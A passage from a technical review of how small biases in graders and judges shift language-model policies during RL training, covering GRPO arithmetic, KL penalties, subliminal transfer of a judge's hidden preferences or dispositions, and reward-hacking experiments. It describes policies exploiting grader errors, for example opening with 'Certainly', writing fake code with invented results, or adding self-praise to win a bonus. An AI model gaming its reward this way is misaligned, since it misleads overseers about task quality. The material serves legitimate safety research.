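α · p(1 − p) · (average of bₓ over prompts)

per update. Suppose a grader adds 0.2 for confidence on a random half of prompts and subtracts 0.2 on the other half. The average is zero, and only chance imbalances between the prompts in each batch move the policy. With 32 new prompts per update and a learning rate of 0.01, these imbalances shift the logit by about 0.009 over 10,400 updates. A constant bias of 0.02, a tenth of the size, shifts it by 0.51.

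Even a modest imbalance prevents the biases from fully cancelling. If the grader favours confidence on 55% of prompts and penalises it on 45%, the average bias is 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.02, which causes the same drift as the constant bias of 0.02. Reusing prompts can also cause drift. In a fixed set of 10,000 prompts with randomly chosen signs, the average typically differs from zero by 0.002. This difference is the same on every pass through the set, so it accumulates, although ten times more slowly than a bias of 0.02.

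The cancellation applies only to a tendency that all prompts share, because a language model can adapt to each prompt. If the grader prefers confidence on history questions and hedging on medical ones, the policy can learn both preferences, since each is consistent within its subject. Biases are most likely to cancel when they flip in a way the policy can't predict from the prompt.

The toy model also assumes that rewarding a confident output raises the logit throughout training. In a real network, rewarding the outputs a grader favours may stop moving the policy toward the grader's preference as the weights change. In some of Kim and Choi's runs, the relationship reversed during training.

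### What stops the drift

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when p is zero, so a grader can't reinforce a trait that the policy never shows. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about entire solution strategies in *Rate or Fate?*, which presents a theory of GRPO with error-prone graders. Rare traits can grow, but slowly. At a learning rate of 1 and a bias of 0.02, a trait that appears in 1% of outputs takes 5,400 updates to reach 50%. One that appears in 0.1% takes about 50,600, nearly five times the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run.

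The drift also slows as p approaches 1. The remaining share of hedged outputs is then roughly 1 / (α · b · T), so doubling the length of the run halves that share. Rad and colleagues find the same rate of decay for wrong answers under a grader that sometimes rejects correct ones. Saturation ends the drift only after the policy has almost completely adopted the preference.

A KL penalty can stop it much earlier. *DeepSeekMath* and similar recipes maximise the average reward minus B times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, where B is the penalty's weight. The policy that does this best is

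π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / B)

as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. A confident output earns b more than an equally good hedged one, so its odds rise by a factor of exp(b / B), and the logit rises by b / B. With a bias of 0.02 and a penalty weight of 0.01, the shift stops at 2 logits, which takes confident wording from 50% to 88% of outputs. It stops there however long the run continues.

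The update rule leads to the same limit. With the penalty, the expected change in the logit becomes α · p(1 − p) · (b − B · (ℓ − ℓ₀)), where ℓ₀ is the starting value. This is zero once the logit has moved by b / B. The learning rate affects how soon the policy reaches this limit. With the penalty, the three runs of 10,400 updates end with 88%, 84% and 61% confident outputs instead of 99.5%, 94% and 62%. The penalty makes almost no difference in the slowest run because the policy is still far from the limit when training ends.

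The KL penalty restrains weak preferences more than strong ones. At *DeepSeekMath*'s weight of 0.04, a bias of 0.02 can shift the log-odds of confident wording by only 0.5. A reward difference of 1 between correct and incorrect answers can shift their log-odds by 25, so the penalty barely limits the effect of the task reward. The penalty is therefore a useful defence against small biases if it is large enough, and recipes that omit it lack this defence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the penalty's weight shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the penalty opposes the pressure from the reward without removing it, and therefore needs careful tuning.

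Clipping is a weaker safeguard because a small bias changes probabilities very little in each batch. Rad and colleagues calculate that when steps are small compared with the clipping thresholds, clipping has almost no effect on the average drift.

### Small biases under GRPO and Adam

The derivation above used the plain difference between a score and its average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the effect of b depends on its size relative to that spread. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division, rather than the subtraction of the mean, as the step that changes what the algorithm optimizes.

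In the tied group described earlier, where only the bias separated the scores, a bonus of 0.0004 would have produced the same advantages as the bonus of 0.4, because the division cancels b. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the division always discards everything except which output scored higher.

This matters even when few groups are tied. In an ordinary group with a spread of 1, a bias of 0.02 pushes the logit by about 0.005 times the learning rate. In a tied group of eight outputs, the push averages 0.46 times the learning rate, about ninety times as much. If one group in a hundred is tied, the tied groups contribute about as much to the policy's confidence as all the others combined. The KL penalty is also much less effective in tied groups. If every group were tied, a penalty weight of 0.04 would allow a shift of more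 than 50 logits, which is no limit in practice.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how damaging this can be with a different kind of small reward. Wang trained agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned a reward of 10, while correctly predicting the next observations added at most 0.1 to an episode's total. When every attempt in a group failed, differences in the prediction reward could dominate the advantages. Wang reduced the weight of the prediction reward to 0.03 and then to 0.01, but the largest advantages stayed between 7 and 9, and in every case the agents ended up succeeding at 1% of tasks or fewer. They learned to stay in situations that were easy to predict. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the prediction reward.

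Wang's software calculated each standard deviation over up to 200 individual steps, which allows larger advantages than a group of eight. The agents could also easily increase the prediction reward by doing less, whereas a judge's preference may be harder to exploit. But the cancellation depends only on the arithmetic and applies to any reward that causes most of the spread in a group.

A noisy grader weakens this effect. If repeated scores of equally good outputs vary by s, the division is by about s, and the bias b counts as b / s. A reward model that always gives the same text the same score lacks this noise, but its other errors on individual outputs have the same effect. The division then enlarges every kind of error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of outputs when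 a reward model gave finely graded, noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and accurate.

The optimizer rescales the gradient a second time. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the root mean square of that weight's recent gradients. If a weight's gradient has a steady part μ and a fluctuating part of size σ, the average step is roughly

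η · μ / √(μ² + σ²)

where η is Adam's learning rate. Multiplying every score by a hundred, or dividing it by a hundred, changes μ and σ together and leaves the step the same. A steady gradient produces nearly full-sized steps, however small it is, provided the fluctuations are smaller still.

In the example with 512 outputs per update, the steady part is 0.005 and the fluctuating part is 0.022, so Adam would move the logit at 22% of its maximum speed. With a batch sixteen times as large, the fluctuations shrink to a quarter of their size and the speed rises to 67% of the maximum. Plain gradient descent would take the same average step with either batch. Developers use larger batches to get cleaner gradients, but under Adam, larger batches can also make the model adopt a consistent bias faster.

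The effect is probably weaker in a real network, where each weight influences many features and the task accounts for most of its gradient. Rottman and colleagues' bound does not include the effect. Adam rescales the gradients from the KL penalty and the reward together, so it shouldn't raise the limit that the penalty sets.

### When noise does not average out

The crossover formula assumes that p stays roughly constant until the bias dominates, an assumption that fails at a high learning rate. With one output per update, the bias and the noise have each moved the logit by about α · s² / b by the time they are equal, or 50α in the example. That is half a logit at a learning rate of 0.01 but 50 logits at a rate of 1, where the noise would have driven the policy to nearly always or nearly never sounding confident long before the bias dominated.

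A standard result for random walks with a steady drift gives the chance that noise will at some point lower the logit by L:

exp(−2 · b · M · L / (α · s²))

where M is the number of outputs per update. Take a fall of 3 logits, from 50% confident outputs to less than 5%, with M = 1. The chance is less than one in 100,000 at a learning rate of 0.01, but about 30% at 0.1. Once there, the policy produces few confident outputs for the grader to reward. At a rate of 0.1, the bias would need some 13,000 updates to bring it back to 50%, which is longer than the whole run of 10,400. Averaging over 512 outputs makes such a fall practically impossible, even at a rate of 1.

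Rad and colleagues compare these chance movements to genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no advantage can spread through a small population by luck. In their analysis, the fluctuations grow with the learning rate, shrink with the square root of the group size, and disappear as a probability approaches 0 or 1. A probability that reaches either extreme by chance therefore tends to stay there. Li and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which some correct solutions become slightly more probable, so the policy samples them more often and reinforces them further. Random scores can therefore have lasting effects on a policy, and in some experiments they have even raised its accuracy.

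A policy can also drift without grader bias or chance. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the correct strategy that is most common at the start gradually displaces other equally correct ones. A policy that already tends toward confident wording might therefore become more confident even under a neutral grader. This is another reason to compare runs under different graders before attributing a shift to one of them.

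### Noisy graders and biased graders

Rad and colleagues' main question is whether an unreliable grader only slows training or changes where it ends. They consider a grader that passes or fails each answer and define

J = (share of correct answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass)

A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that guesses at random has J = 0. In the paper's equations, the probability of a wrong answer falls toward zero whenever J is positive, but it falls more slowly when J is lower. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect grader. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

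They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with GRPO, using eight outputs per prompt and no KL penalty, while randomly flipping unit test results. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training.

| Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
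| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction near J = 0 is clear. The claim about a common end point has less support, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues leave open where those runs would have finished. The theory also assumes small steps, ignores the randomness of finite samples in its main results, and treats the grader's errors as independent, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct.

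That last assumption excludes consistent biases. A grader might pass 90% of correct confident answers, 80% of correct hedged ones, 30% of wrong confident ones and 20% of wrong hedged ones. Its J would be 0.6 for either kind of wording, so the policy should learn to answer correctly. But confidence raises the pass rate by ten percentage points whether the answer is right or wrong, so the policy should also learn to sound confident. As with correctness, a smaller gap in pass rates only slows the change, and a long enough run without a KL penalty leads to the same end point.

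*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested graders whose errors follow a pattern. OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base were trained on sums with decimals, using a close relative of GRPO. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but hardly affected final accuracy, as Rad and colleagues would predict. A grader that rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format also only delayed learning. The models first stopped using the format and then learned the sums. They had permanently adopted a bias of the grader that had nothing to do with arithmetic, though accuracy alone would make the grader's errors look like harmless noise.

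Graders that passed wrong answers did more damage. One accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to begin with that word, and their accuracy levelled off below that of normal training because their outputs passed whether or not the sum was right. When the word was "python", the models wrote code-like text followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The share of wrong answers that a grader passed at the start did not predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even when that share was very low. This fits the one-feature model, in which a rare trait with a large reward can spread quickly after a slow start.

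Egashira and colleagues also compared graders that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value with graders that accepted them on both sides. The two-sided graders made strictly more errors, yet accuracy only levelled off under them, while it could collapse under the one-sided graders.

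## Experiments with judges that hide a preference

Egashira and colleagues built graders that rewarded something visible in the output, such as the word "Certainly". Kim and Choi tested a harder case, in which the outputs can't express the judge's preference. A judge with a preference for sloths scored a policy's lists of numbers or invented words, and they tested whether the policy came to prefer sloths.

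### The design

The policies were two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. In some runs they were asked for lists of made-up words, and in others for lists of numbers with two decimals, such as 3.41. The rules excluded animal names, and a list that broke the rules got the lowest score in its group. Number lists could contain only digits, periods, commas and spaces, so they couldn't include any words.

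The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model with a preference for one animal. In half of the experiments, the preference came from a system prompt, an instruction at the start of the judge's input, which said that it loved sloths and thought about them constantly. In the other half, it came from fine-tuning the judge on 400 examples. The judge's score for a list was the log-likelihood it assigned to the list, which measures how readily it would have written the same list itself. A judge with a preference for sloths assigns some lists a slightly higher likelihood than a judge with a preference for lemurs does, and the preference can reach the policy only through these slight differences.

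Each run lasted 80 GRPO steps. Every step used 32 prompts with eight outputs each, so the judge gave 20,480 scores per run. The learning rate started at one millionth and fell linearly to zero. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

Because policies also drift for reasons that have nothing to do with animals, Kim and Choi trained them in pairs. Both runs in a pair started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but one judge loved sloths, for example, and the other loved lemurs. The measure of preference, B, is the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 test sentences about favourite animals. Transfer is half the difference between the changes in B:

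S = ½ · [(change in B under the sloth judge) − (change in B under the lemur judge)]

S is positive if each policy has moved toward its own judge's animal relative to the other policy.

One result shows why the pairing is necessary. When Llama wrote numbers for judges with system prompts, B fell by an average of 0.59 under the sloth judge and 0.77 under the lemur judge over eight pairs. Both judges pushed the policy toward lemurs for reasons they shared, but the sloth judge pushed less, so S was +0.09. The sloth-judge runs alone would have suggested that a sloth-loving judge makes a policy prefer lemurs. Across the whole design, this shared movement varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the part that depended on the judge's animal.

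### Transfer in 18 of 48 cells

Two policies, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals make 48 combinations, or cells. In two of them, the starting policy broke the rules too often for training to be worthwhile. The other 46 had between 8 and 28 pairs of runs each. Seventeen cells showed transfer at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about one finding in twenty should be a false alarm. One more just missed the threshold, at 5.6%. All 18 shifts were toward the judge's animal, and six occurred with number lists.

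The count depends on the statistical test. A stricter correction, which makes no assumptions about how the cells depend on one another, leaves ten at a rate of 10%. A looser one-sided test gives 24, of which 22 moved toward the judge's animal and two moved away. Chance would produce two or three in each direction. The evidence that some preferences transfer is therefore stronger than the evidence for most individual cells. Too few runs can't fully explain the failures, because 17 of the 28 cells without an established effect had at least 16 pairs.

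The lists in one successful cell did contain hints. Early in training, 13–18% of Qwen's lists of made-up words in the warbler–slug experiment included words such as "squishy" and "gooey", which the slug-loving judge scored slightly higher. The other 17 results hold without this cell.

Kim and Choi also tested which part of the score carried the preference. They had both judges score every output and split each score into the average of the two, c, and half of their difference, s. They then trained policies on

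r = c + α · s

Setting α to 1 gives the normal score, 0 removes everything that distinguishes the two judges, and 2 doubles the bias. Another condition replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that preserved only their order. The table gives S for two sloth–lemur cells, each averaged over eight pairs.

| Reward | Llama, made-up words, fine-tuned judge | Llama, numbers, prompted judge |
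|---|---|---|
| normal score | +0.073 | +0.089 |
| rank order only | +0.060 | +0.095 |
| difference between judges removed | −0.034 | +0.004 |
| difference between judges doubled | +0.118 | +0.045 |

When the difference between the judges was removed, the preference no longer transferred, although the policies still moved about as far from their starting point and followed the rules as often. The preference therefore came from the part of the score on which the judges disagreed. Only 0.4–4% of the judges' effect on scores depended on the animal, and the rest was common to both judges.

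In the one-feature model of the previous section, doubling the bias should double its effect. Here S rose in one cell and fell in the other, and chance could explain either change, so eight pairs were too few to test the prediction.

The rank-order result connects these experiments with the information bound. Each ranking of eight outputs carries at most 15.3 bits, so the 2,560 groups in a run carry at most about 39,000 bits. Even if nearly all of the ranking reflects other things, that is far more than the one bit needed to identify which of two animals the judge loves.

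### How the preference reaches the policy

The expression given earlier for the effect of one step on a preference, ΔB ≈ α · Σ Aᵢ · kᵢ, also explains how number lists can convey a liking for sloths. At the first step, both policies in a pair are identical, so subtracting one judge's effect from the other's gives

ΔS ≈ α · Σ dᵢ · kᵢ = α · N · corr(d, k) · σ_d · σ_k

Here dᵢ is half the difference between the advantages that the two judges give to output i, and kᵢ is defined as before. N is the number of outputs in the step, 256, and the σ terms are standard deviations. The sum is N times the covariance of d and k. A sloth judge moves the policy toward sloths if it gives higher advantages than the lemur judge does to lists that become more likely as the policy's preference for sloths increases.

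Kim and Choi use this expression to divide the process into four stages, and a preference can fail to get through at any of them. In emission, the judge's animal must affect the judge's scores by more than the normal variation between judges with the same animal. In absorption, the affected scores must fall on outputs that push the policy's preference in the right direction, which the correlation of d and k measures. In transfer, these pushes accumulate over the run. In behaviour, the resulting shift must reach the answers the policy gives.

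Emission was present in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges scoring made-up words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges scoring numbers favoured larger or smaller values depending on the animal in their system prompt, but this preference was unrelated to the animal's real size.

These leanings mostly persisted when Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate" in the judge's prompt. In a comparison of six cells, policies moved toward the animal in five when the judge loved it, in three when the judge hated it, and in two when the judge had only "read about" it. Much of the effect on the policy apparently comes from the animal's name appearing in the judge's prompt, whatever attitude the prompt expresses.

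A stricter test used prompts that named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked. The judge's preferred animal then affected the scores at most a fifth as much. Average transfer over two cells was +0.018, which was not quite distinguishable from zero. Kim and Choi also fine-tuned judges on balanced comparisons of two animals. These judges preferred the intended animal on new comparisons, and their scores moved the policy, but not toward that animal.

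Absorption helps to explain why. For one set of experiments with Llama and number lists, Kim and Choi fine-tuned eight judges for each animal, using the same preference data and changing only the random seed. In the elephant–tiger experiments, one seed gave an absorption of −0.41 and an S of −0.093, while another gave +0.42 and +0.092. The first pair of judges moved the policies away from the judges' own animals, and the second pair moved them closer. Across 48 such combinations, absorption and transfer had a correlation of 0.65, but there was no transfer on average across seeds. Each judge's bias was consistent because its weights stayed fixed throughout the run, but the direction in which it pushed the policy depended on the random seed.

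Even so, absorption does not reliably predict a cell's final result. The cell with the highest absorption, +0.42, ended with an S of only +0.007. When Kim and Choi used absorption to predict which cells would have an established effect, they were right 57% of the time. Predicting that no cell would have one was right 61% of the time.

### Changes of direction during training

In the one-feature model, a bias pushes the policy in the same direction throughout the run. That would happen here only if the correlation between d and k kept its sign, and in some cells it did not.

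In one warbler–slug cell, the correlation was close to zero at the start and developed only as the policy changed. In one of Qwen's elephant–tiger cells, the correlation went from +0.26 to −0.38 in runs under the elephant judge, yet all four pairs that Kim and Choi recorded in detail ended closer to their own judges' animals. Another elephant–tiger cell shows how such a reversal can happen. The part of the score common to both judges trained the policy to write smaller numbers. Among lists of small numbers, those the elephant judge favoured pushed the policy away from elephants. The policy was now producing different lists for the two unchanged judges to score.

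As a result, the correlation late in training had the same sign as the final S in only 51 of 102 recorded pairs, no better than guessing. When Kim and Choi instead added up the pushes over the whole run, calculated from the starting policy's values of k, the sign of the total matched in only 55 of the 102.

They got much better results by recalculating the gradient of B at saved points in the run and applying it to the weight changes that followed. This gave the right sign for the change in S in 59 of 60 intervals. It is mainly a check on the calculus, since it uses weight changes that had already happened. But it shows that the final preference is still a sum of small steps, although the direction of the later steps can't be known at the start.

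The optimizer, a variant of Adam called AdamW, also makes predictions from the start of training less reliable. In six cells that Kim and Choi analysed in detail, typically only about a fifth of the push along the initial direction showed up in the final preference. Adaptive optimizers can still pass on hidden preferences, however. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on text from a teacher with a hidden preference. Plain gradient descent failed to pass it on because a few very large gradients obscured a small but consistent one. Adam shrank the large gradients and let the small one accumulate, much as the earlier calculation for a steady bias suggests.

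Chance had a large effect too. S varied between pairs in the same cell with a standard deviation of about 0.034, while the average S in the 18 successful cells was 0.035. After 20,480 scores, a typical successful cell was roughly at the crossover described in the previous section, where bias and noise have moved the policy equally far. One pair of runs therefore provides very little information, and Kim and Choi estimate that each cell needs at least eight pairs.

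The only longer runs suggest that the bias doesn't become more dominant with longer training, contrary to the simple model. Kim and Choi trained one sloth–lemur cell, with eight pairs, for 160 steps at a constant learning rate. S peaked at +0.100 around step 48 and fell to +0.018 by the end. With only one cell, the decline may not be typical. But the main runs couldn't have shown such a decline clearly, because their falling learning rate made 80 steps equivalent to about 40 at the full rate, slightly fewer than the longer runs took to reach their peak.

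The KL penalty did not prevent transfer. In the cells where Qwen wrote numbers for a prompted judge, the policy ended about 0.09 nats from its starting distribution, yet one of these cells still had an established effect. A shift in preference this small requires little movement, so the penalty barely opposes it. The penalty did affect how B changed during training. In two Llama cells with made-up words, B moved away from its starting value and then came partway back, and most of this return disappeared when Kim and Choi removed the penalty. In two Qwen cells, removing it only made the movements larger.

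### Judges built on other models

In all the experiments so far, the judge and the policy started from the same model. Kim and Choi repeated the 46 cells with a Qwen judge scoring Llama's outputs and a Llama judge scoring Qwen's. No cell had an established effect. The average S was +0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, while judges built on the policy's own model averaged +0.016.

They then replaced the judges in eight of the successful cells with larger models of eight billion parameters, one from each family. None of the 16 combinations produced an established effect. Using a judge from the policy's own family didn't help. Average S on the same seeds fell from +0.041 to −0.007 with that larger judge and to +0.012 with the one from the other family.

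The new judges' animals affected their scores about as much as before, and in most cases those scores moved the policy by a broadly similar amount. But the new judges favoured different lists. The score differences between two animals under a new judge had a correlation of at most 0.12 with those under the policy's own model. Each model seems to have its own accidental associations between animals and strings of numbers, so a list that a Llama judge favours because of sloths has no particular connection with sloths in Qwen. Made-up words are a partial exception because every judge favours the letters of its animal's name, but this shared preference was too weak to produce an established effect.

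Whether a teacher model's preference passes to a student trained on its text can similarly depend on whether the two share a base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recall an earlier finding that a teacher's liking for owls passed to a student with the same base model but not to one with a different base.

A developer whose judge is built on a different model than the policy therefore has some protection against this hidden route, but not against a preference that the outputs can show openly. If a judge scores confident answers too high, training makes confident text more likely, so the policy sounds more confident whichever model the judge is built on. Egashira and colleagues' graders were simple programs that shared no model with the policy, and policies still learned to write "Certainly".

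### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi next replaced the animals with dispositions that a developer would not want. They wrote in one judge's system prompt that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and substituted polite, gentle or neutral in the other's. The policies again wrote only numbers or made-up words. B now measured how the policy described its own manner, using sentences such as "I am rude" and "I am polite". Three pairs of dispositions, two policies and two kinds of list gave 12 cells, each with 40 pairs of runs.

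At the end of training, six cells had an established effect. Four had moved toward the judge's disposition and two away from it. The effect was largest in Qwen policies that wrote made-up words for a harsh judge, where the average S was 0.95 times its standard deviation across pairs. This means the direction was fairly dependable, not that the policy had become very harsh. In three cells, the policy's answer probabilities on 80 forced-choice questions shifted toward the judge's disposition, by at most one percentage point.

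Both reversals occurred when Qwen wrote numbers. Under the persuasive judge, the policy was more inclined to call itself persuasive at steps 8 and 16, but less inclined by step 64. Under the rude judge, it moved toward politeness from step 48 onward. But some of its answers to other questions had shifted toward rudeness, so the measures gave conflicting evidence of what the policy had learned.

Kim and Choi suggest checking a judge before training by having it score a sample of the policy's outputs under opposite dispositions and measuring emission and absorption. Results from the 12 cells partly support this proposal. The three with absorption closest to zero showed no transfer at any step, and the other nine all initially moved in the predicted direction. But two of the six established effects ended in the opposite direction, so a developer using the check would have predicted the wrong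 direction for the finished policy in those cases. The prompts in each pair differed by one adjective, so the result may also depend partly on the word itself, as it did with the animals.

### Small shifts in small models

An S of 0.035 means the odds of "sloth" against "lemur" in the test sentences differ by about 7% between the two runs. If one policy chose each animal half the time, the other would choose its judge's animal 51.7% of the time.

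The difference was even harder to find in the policies' own answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells, and in two of them the choice of animal shifted toward the judge's preferred one, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither shift was established after correction for the number of cells. One reason the difference is hard to find is that a shift may affect only some ways of writing a word. In one sloth–lemur cell, S was large, but the tendency to write the capitalized "Sloth" barely changed. Direct answers usually begin with a capital letter, so the policy's answers stayed the same.

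These are small effects from short runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had 130 times as many updates. If S grew in proportion, it would exceed 4 logits, enough to take a policy from 50% to about 99%. But S fell during the 160-step runs, which is good reason to doubt this extrapolation. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and larger ones could have more or fewer accidental associations for a judge to exploit.

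The training had no real task either. Apart from the format rules, the judge rewarded only text to which it assigned high probability. Because the judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, most of its score reflected probabilities the policy already assigned. In ordinary training, differences in quality would account for much of the score, which could weaken the effect of a faint preference.

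A log-likelihood is also much finer than the grades that judges normally write, so it can separate two lists that any judge would give 5 out of 10. Rounding to whole grades might not erase a small bias, but it would add noise and create many ties. A preference worth 0.02 of a grade, for example, should still move about one output in fifty into the next grade. The rank-order condition doesn't test the effect of rounding, because its rankings came from unrounded likelihoods.

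### Preference labels collected before training

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested an even simpler signal from the judge. They used Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge. The policy wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge calculated the likelihood of each continuation twice, once with a system prompt that told it to love cats, lions or pandas and once with a neutral prompt. The continuation whose likelihood rose most under the biased prompt became the preferred response, and the one whose likelihood rose least became the rejected one.

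Magistrali and colleagues then trained the policy on these fixed choices, either by fine-tuning on 10,000 preferred responses or by direct preference optimization (DPO) on 30,000 pairs. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For each animal, they trained one model on the original labels and one with the labels swapped, then asked both to pick a favourite from five animals, in 50 versions of the question. The table shows how much more probability the first model gave to the target animal than the second, apparently in percentage points. For the second round, each trained model wrote new sequences, which the judge labelled again.

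| Animal | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.2 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| lion | 2.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| panda | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The shifts for cats and lions under DPO are much larger than anything in Kim and Choi's sampled answers, and comparable to those from training on number sequences written by a biased model. Relative to a control, DPO raised the preferences for cats and lions by 5.5 and 9.5 points, while training on the number sequences raised them by 6.5 and 1.4. For pandas, the number sequences had a much larger effect than DPO, 4.6 points against 0.3.

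Magistrali and colleagues state that the transferred traits can grow stronger over repeated rounds. Their results support this for fine-tuning, where the gap widened for all three animals, but not for DPO, where it narrowed for all three. Their margins of error reflect only the 50 questions, and they trained one model per condition. Given how much Kim and Choi's results varied between seeds, some of these differences may be due to chance.

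The comparison with a biased model's text matters because Magistrali and colleagues describe each of their labels as carrying one bit, while a written sequence can carry hundreds. One bit is right for the label once the pair is fixed, but the judge also chose the pair from five continuations. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five, so each choice can carry up to 4.3 bits, and 30,000 choices can carry up to about 130,000 bits.

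The swapped labels better illustrate how little information a large shift requires. Both DPO models trained on the same pairs, but one had all the labels reversed. That difference is one bit for the entire dataset, yet the models ended up 13 points apart in their preference for cats. The bit affected every pair in the same direction, so a large shift is what we would expect from the earlier distinction between the information in a run and the movement of the policy.

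These labels are a more concentrated signal than a live judge's scores. Subtracting the neutral likelihood removes most of what a biased judge shares with any other judge, and picking the two extremes from five widens the remaining contrast. In Kim and Choi's live training, the policy received the full score, at most 4% of which depended on the animal. Fixed labels also cover only text the policy wrote before training, so they don't include new lists on which the judge's preference might push the other way. The live runs drew new outputs at every step, and changes in those outputs caused the reversals. Fixed labels are therefore closer to the steady push of the one-feature model, while the live runs are closer to how developers use GRPO.

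Magistrali and colleagues also tried a judge that worked more like an ordinary one. It saw two sequences, was told to choose the one that better matched its inner preferences, and answered with a letter. They averaged the probabilities of the two possible letters over both orders of presentation. When only a system prompt biased the judge, the preference did not transfer in the intended direction. When the target animal was cats, the model trained on the original labels preferred them less than the swapped model did on all 50 questions. Judges fine-tuned to prefer the target animal did better for lions and pandas, but still failed for cats.

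Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a student model on text from a teacher model that had learned an arbitrary numerical function. The text was unrelated to the function. The student learned part of the function when trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, but none of it when trained on the words alone. In both cases, a hidden trait was detectable in a model's exact probabilities but largely disappeared from its final choices.

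## Experiments that vary the bias, the run length and the learning rate

Kim and Choi trained nearly all their policies for 80 steps on one learning-rate schedule, so their results provide little evidence of how the outcome depends on run length or learning rate. Other researchers have planted errors in a grader, or measured errors it already had, and then varied how reliably exploiting the error raised the policy's reward, how long training lasted or how much each step changed the policy. Most of them were studying reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing the task well, often by taking one of the grader's preferences to an extreme.

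### Bonuses added to a judge's score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for health questions. A larger language model scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge looked for one planted feature, which could be certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. Any answer that had the feature received an extra 0.5. The bonus was large, because a rubric score above 0.5 already counted as success.

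The table gives the step at which each policy began to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues defined this as the first step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both exceeded set thresholds. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

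| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| health | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| health | certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| instructions | certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| instructions | layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| health | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| instructions | blessings | – | never |
| health | layout | – | never |

The same bonus took hold after 68 steps in one run and 478 in another. Broadly, features that accompanied good answers spread early and features that accompanied bad ones spread late. The one-feature model left this out because it assumed that quality has nothing to do with wording. Without that assumption, the expected step becomes

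α · p(1 − p) · (b + Δq)

where Δq is the average quality of answers with the feature minus that of answers without it. Self-praise was more common in weak answers, which cancelled part of its bonus. In the two runs without exploitation, Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely, which would make p(1 − p) tiny.

Wang and colleagues repeated some of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Features with lower odds ratios still took longer to catch on, but the size of the bonus barely affected how fast a feature spread afterwards. The rewarded layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at all three bonus sizes. They attribute this to the layout's difficulty, because the model produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes too.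 If rubric scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a quarter of the answers have the feature, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 widens the gap in advantage between answers with and without the feature by only two-thirds.

Self-praise spread late but did the most damage. The model scored 42.8 on the health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. These results come from one small policy and one judge model.

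### How reliably an error pays

Egashira and colleagues directly varied how consistently a grader made an error. They reused the grader of decimal sums that rewarded the word "python", which had led models to write fake code. When the grader passed answers containing the word only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models never learned to exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than normal.

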